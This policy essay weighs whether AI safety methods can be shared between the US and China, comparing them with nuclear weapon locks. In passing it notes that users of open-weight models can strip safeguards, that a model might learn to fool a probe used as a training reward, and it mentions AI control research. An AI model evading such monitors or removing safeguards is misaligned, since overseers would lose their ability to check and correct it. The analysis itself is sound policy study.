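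Secrecy is no longer an obstacle to sharing what has been published. A Chinese engineer needs no agreement between governments to read how OpenAI trained its model to follow instructions. But companies keep other knowledge private, including their training data, their latest methods for testing a model's worst behavior and their results for unreleased models. Some knowledge is also tacit, such as how to notice that contractors are ranking answers carelessly.

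But publication also weakens the argument that rivals mainly need more information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that Chinese laboratories knew about the Western practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partial exception, since its tests were becoming more like American and British ones. If companies do not use methods that they can read about for free, sending them more documents will not help much.

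Public methods also reach people who want them for other purposes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment techniques serve whatever values their owner chooses. They cite reports that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. PALs are similar in that anyone with the code can unlock the weapon, but they don't help a government control what its citizens read.

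### Companies in place of governments

The American government controlled the designs of its nuclear weapons, so a president could decide what to tell Moscow. But most of the best AI safety knowledge belongs to private companies, so the two governments don't have it to exchange. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that, by several accounts, the new US-China channel for AI incidents is just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing group of technical experts.

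Companies have their own reasons not to share safety methods. A method may be a selling point, and it may reveal how a product works. Competition law can make even two American companies nervous about working together, and export controls limit what they can send abroad. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competing laboratories could reduce risk more by coordinating than by working separately, partly because each would then have a stake in the others' safety. That is plausible, but companies can ignore a rival's safety more easily than its market share.

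Reactor aid is a better precedent here than the locks. Governments paid private Western companies to do much of that work, and plant operators formed their own association to help each other. AI companies have made a similar but modest start. The contributors to the Singapore report include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed on research priorities, which is much less than handing over a working safeguard, but it shows that the companies' experts can talk about safety while their governments argue about chips.

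### Copies and proof of use

The United States needed well over a decade to fit use controls to all its weapons. A developer can copy a software safeguard to thousands of computers in an afternoon, so good AI safety methods could spread much faster than use controls did.

The dangers spread quickly too. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and have a chain of command, as Yang points out, and most AI risk has none of these features. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A safeguard in those models would protect people far beyond China, including many Americans, so the United States has a more direct interest in Chinese safety work than it had in most Soviet locks.

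Many Chinese models have weights that anyone can download, however, and their users can take the safeguards off. How easily depends on the safeguard. Ball and Hackemann compare three places where a developer can control a model:

- Filtering the training data requires access to the whole training process and enormous computing power, but it changes what the model knows.
- Later training, such as RLHF, requires the weights and moderate to high computing power. Its effects last, but an attacker can often train them away.
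- Hidden instructions and filters on a running model cost little and are easy to change, but they don't go deep.

The safeguards that are easiest to hand over are therefore also the easiest to remove. Casper and colleagues consider data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove once the weights are public. A company has to decide what data to leave out before it trains the model, so advice on filtering is too late if it arrives after release.

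Checking whether a rival uses an AI safeguard is in some ways easier than checking whether it uses a warhead lock, because outsiders can question a released model themselves, whereas no American could have run such a test on a Soviet warhead. If an American tester sends a Chinese chatbot 1,000 typical requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses every one, its true failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.3 percent.

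The test is limited because a clever attacker will not send typical requests. It also doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which may be the most powerful. Checking those would take inspections or technical proofs, and Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying how much computing power a developer has used as still at an early stage. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centers are and what their internal systems can do. This resembles the 1988 exchange of yields from past nuclear tests, but each side in that exchange could compare the other's figures with its own seismic records. The United States and China would have no similar way to check claims about each other's secret models.

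### A lead of months

A basic lock could not help the Soviet Union catch up in building bombs. In AI, a small gain might matter because the leaders are not far ahead. Casper and colleagues put the best models with public weights 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the skill. RAND argues that even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress speeds up.

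If the United States is six months ahead and a shared method saves Chinese developers one month, the lead shrinks by a sixth. But a short lead also means that Chinese researchers may soon find the method themselves. If they would have found it a month later, keeping it secret delays them by only that month, and sharing it makes Chinese systems safer only a month sooner. A short lead is therefore not a strong argument for or against sharing. The decision still depends on how much safety and how much capability the method adds.

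That month could matter more than it seems if both countries are racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Racing companies also tend to move people from safety to capabilities. A rival might therefore not find the safety method on its own until after it had released the system that needed it.

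### The danger to the builder

Soviet leaders had reason to fear an unauthorized launch because the United States might have retaliated. Someone who builds a badly aligned AI system may be in danger even sooner, since the system will be running on the builder's own computers. Casper and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, and that their staff may struggle to verify whether the supervision works. Such a company should want a better method of supervision for its own sake, so its rivals would have less need for proof that it was using one.

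This is probably the best argument that AI safety methods are easier to share than locks were, but it works only if the builder believes in the danger. American officers were in the path of any Soviet retaliation, and by Blair's account they still left their missile codes at eight zeros. An AI company may decide that the risk is small and that it would lose a lot by delaying. It also has less to fear from misuse, because other people suffer most of the harm when a criminal uses its model.

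A safety method that protects the country building an AI can even leave the country that supplied the method worse off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI obey its developers plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A government that no longer fears its own AI might use it more boldly against others. The paper suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone finer control over what a system does, and mentions AI control research as promising. AI control methods limit the damage a system can do even if its aims are bad. They resemble the fences and detectors at Russian nuclear sites more than a lock inside a warhead.

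### The methods side by side

The table compares three nuclear methods with four from AI. "Separable" means a recipient can use the method without getting a more powerful weapon or model. "Gain" means any strength the recipient gets besides safety, and "exposure" means what the giver reveals about itself. An asterisk marks a judgment.

| Method | Separable? | Gain to the recipient | Exposure of the giver | Know-how needed | Proof of use |
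|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PAL | Yes | Perhaps readier weapons* | Very low | Low | None without inspection |
| Advanced PAL | Mostly, but it has to suit the warhead | Readier weapons, perhaps design lessons* | High, because of the tamper protection | High | None without inspection |
| Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) | Yes | Small* | Low* | Moderate; record-keeping takes training | Fair where visitors can see the site |
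| Instruction training | No | Large in 2022, probably small now* | Low for published methods, higher for data* | Moderate to high | Partial; outsiders can question released models |
| Interpretability | Partly | Uncertain; experiments conflict | Moderate* | High* | Weak* |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | Minimal to moderate* | Moderate* | High for weapons and hacking* | Weak, though technical proofs may come |
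| Incident reporting | Yes* | Minimal* | Low to moderate* | Low* | Weak; a company can hide an incident* |

Instruction training has no real nuclear counterpart, because it is the only method here that makes a system safer and more powerful in the same step. Interpretability could come to do both as well. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, has trained a probe to detect when a model is making things up, then used the probe's readings as a reward in further training. Critics worry that the model will learn to fool the probe. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's own researchers agree that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

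Dangerous-capability tests are not fully separable from the capabilities they measure, because a developer can use a set of hacking tasks to train a model to hack, by rewarding it for each task it solves. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that good tests should measure how far a model moves a real attacker toward causing harm, not just whether it completes a task. Designing such a test requires knowing what attackers still lack, so sharing the test can reveal information that a government may not want to discuss with a rival. In this respect the tests are more like an advanced PAL than a simple one, and Ding's point about engineers needing to trust each other probably applies.

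Incident reporting comes closest to the simple PAL. It needs little technical knowledge, and the United States may have more to learn from China than China has to learn from it. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it. The main difficulty is timing. A report on how someone got past a model's safeguards helps the other country's engineers protect their own models, but that country's hackers can also use it to attack the original model until the company fixes the weakness.
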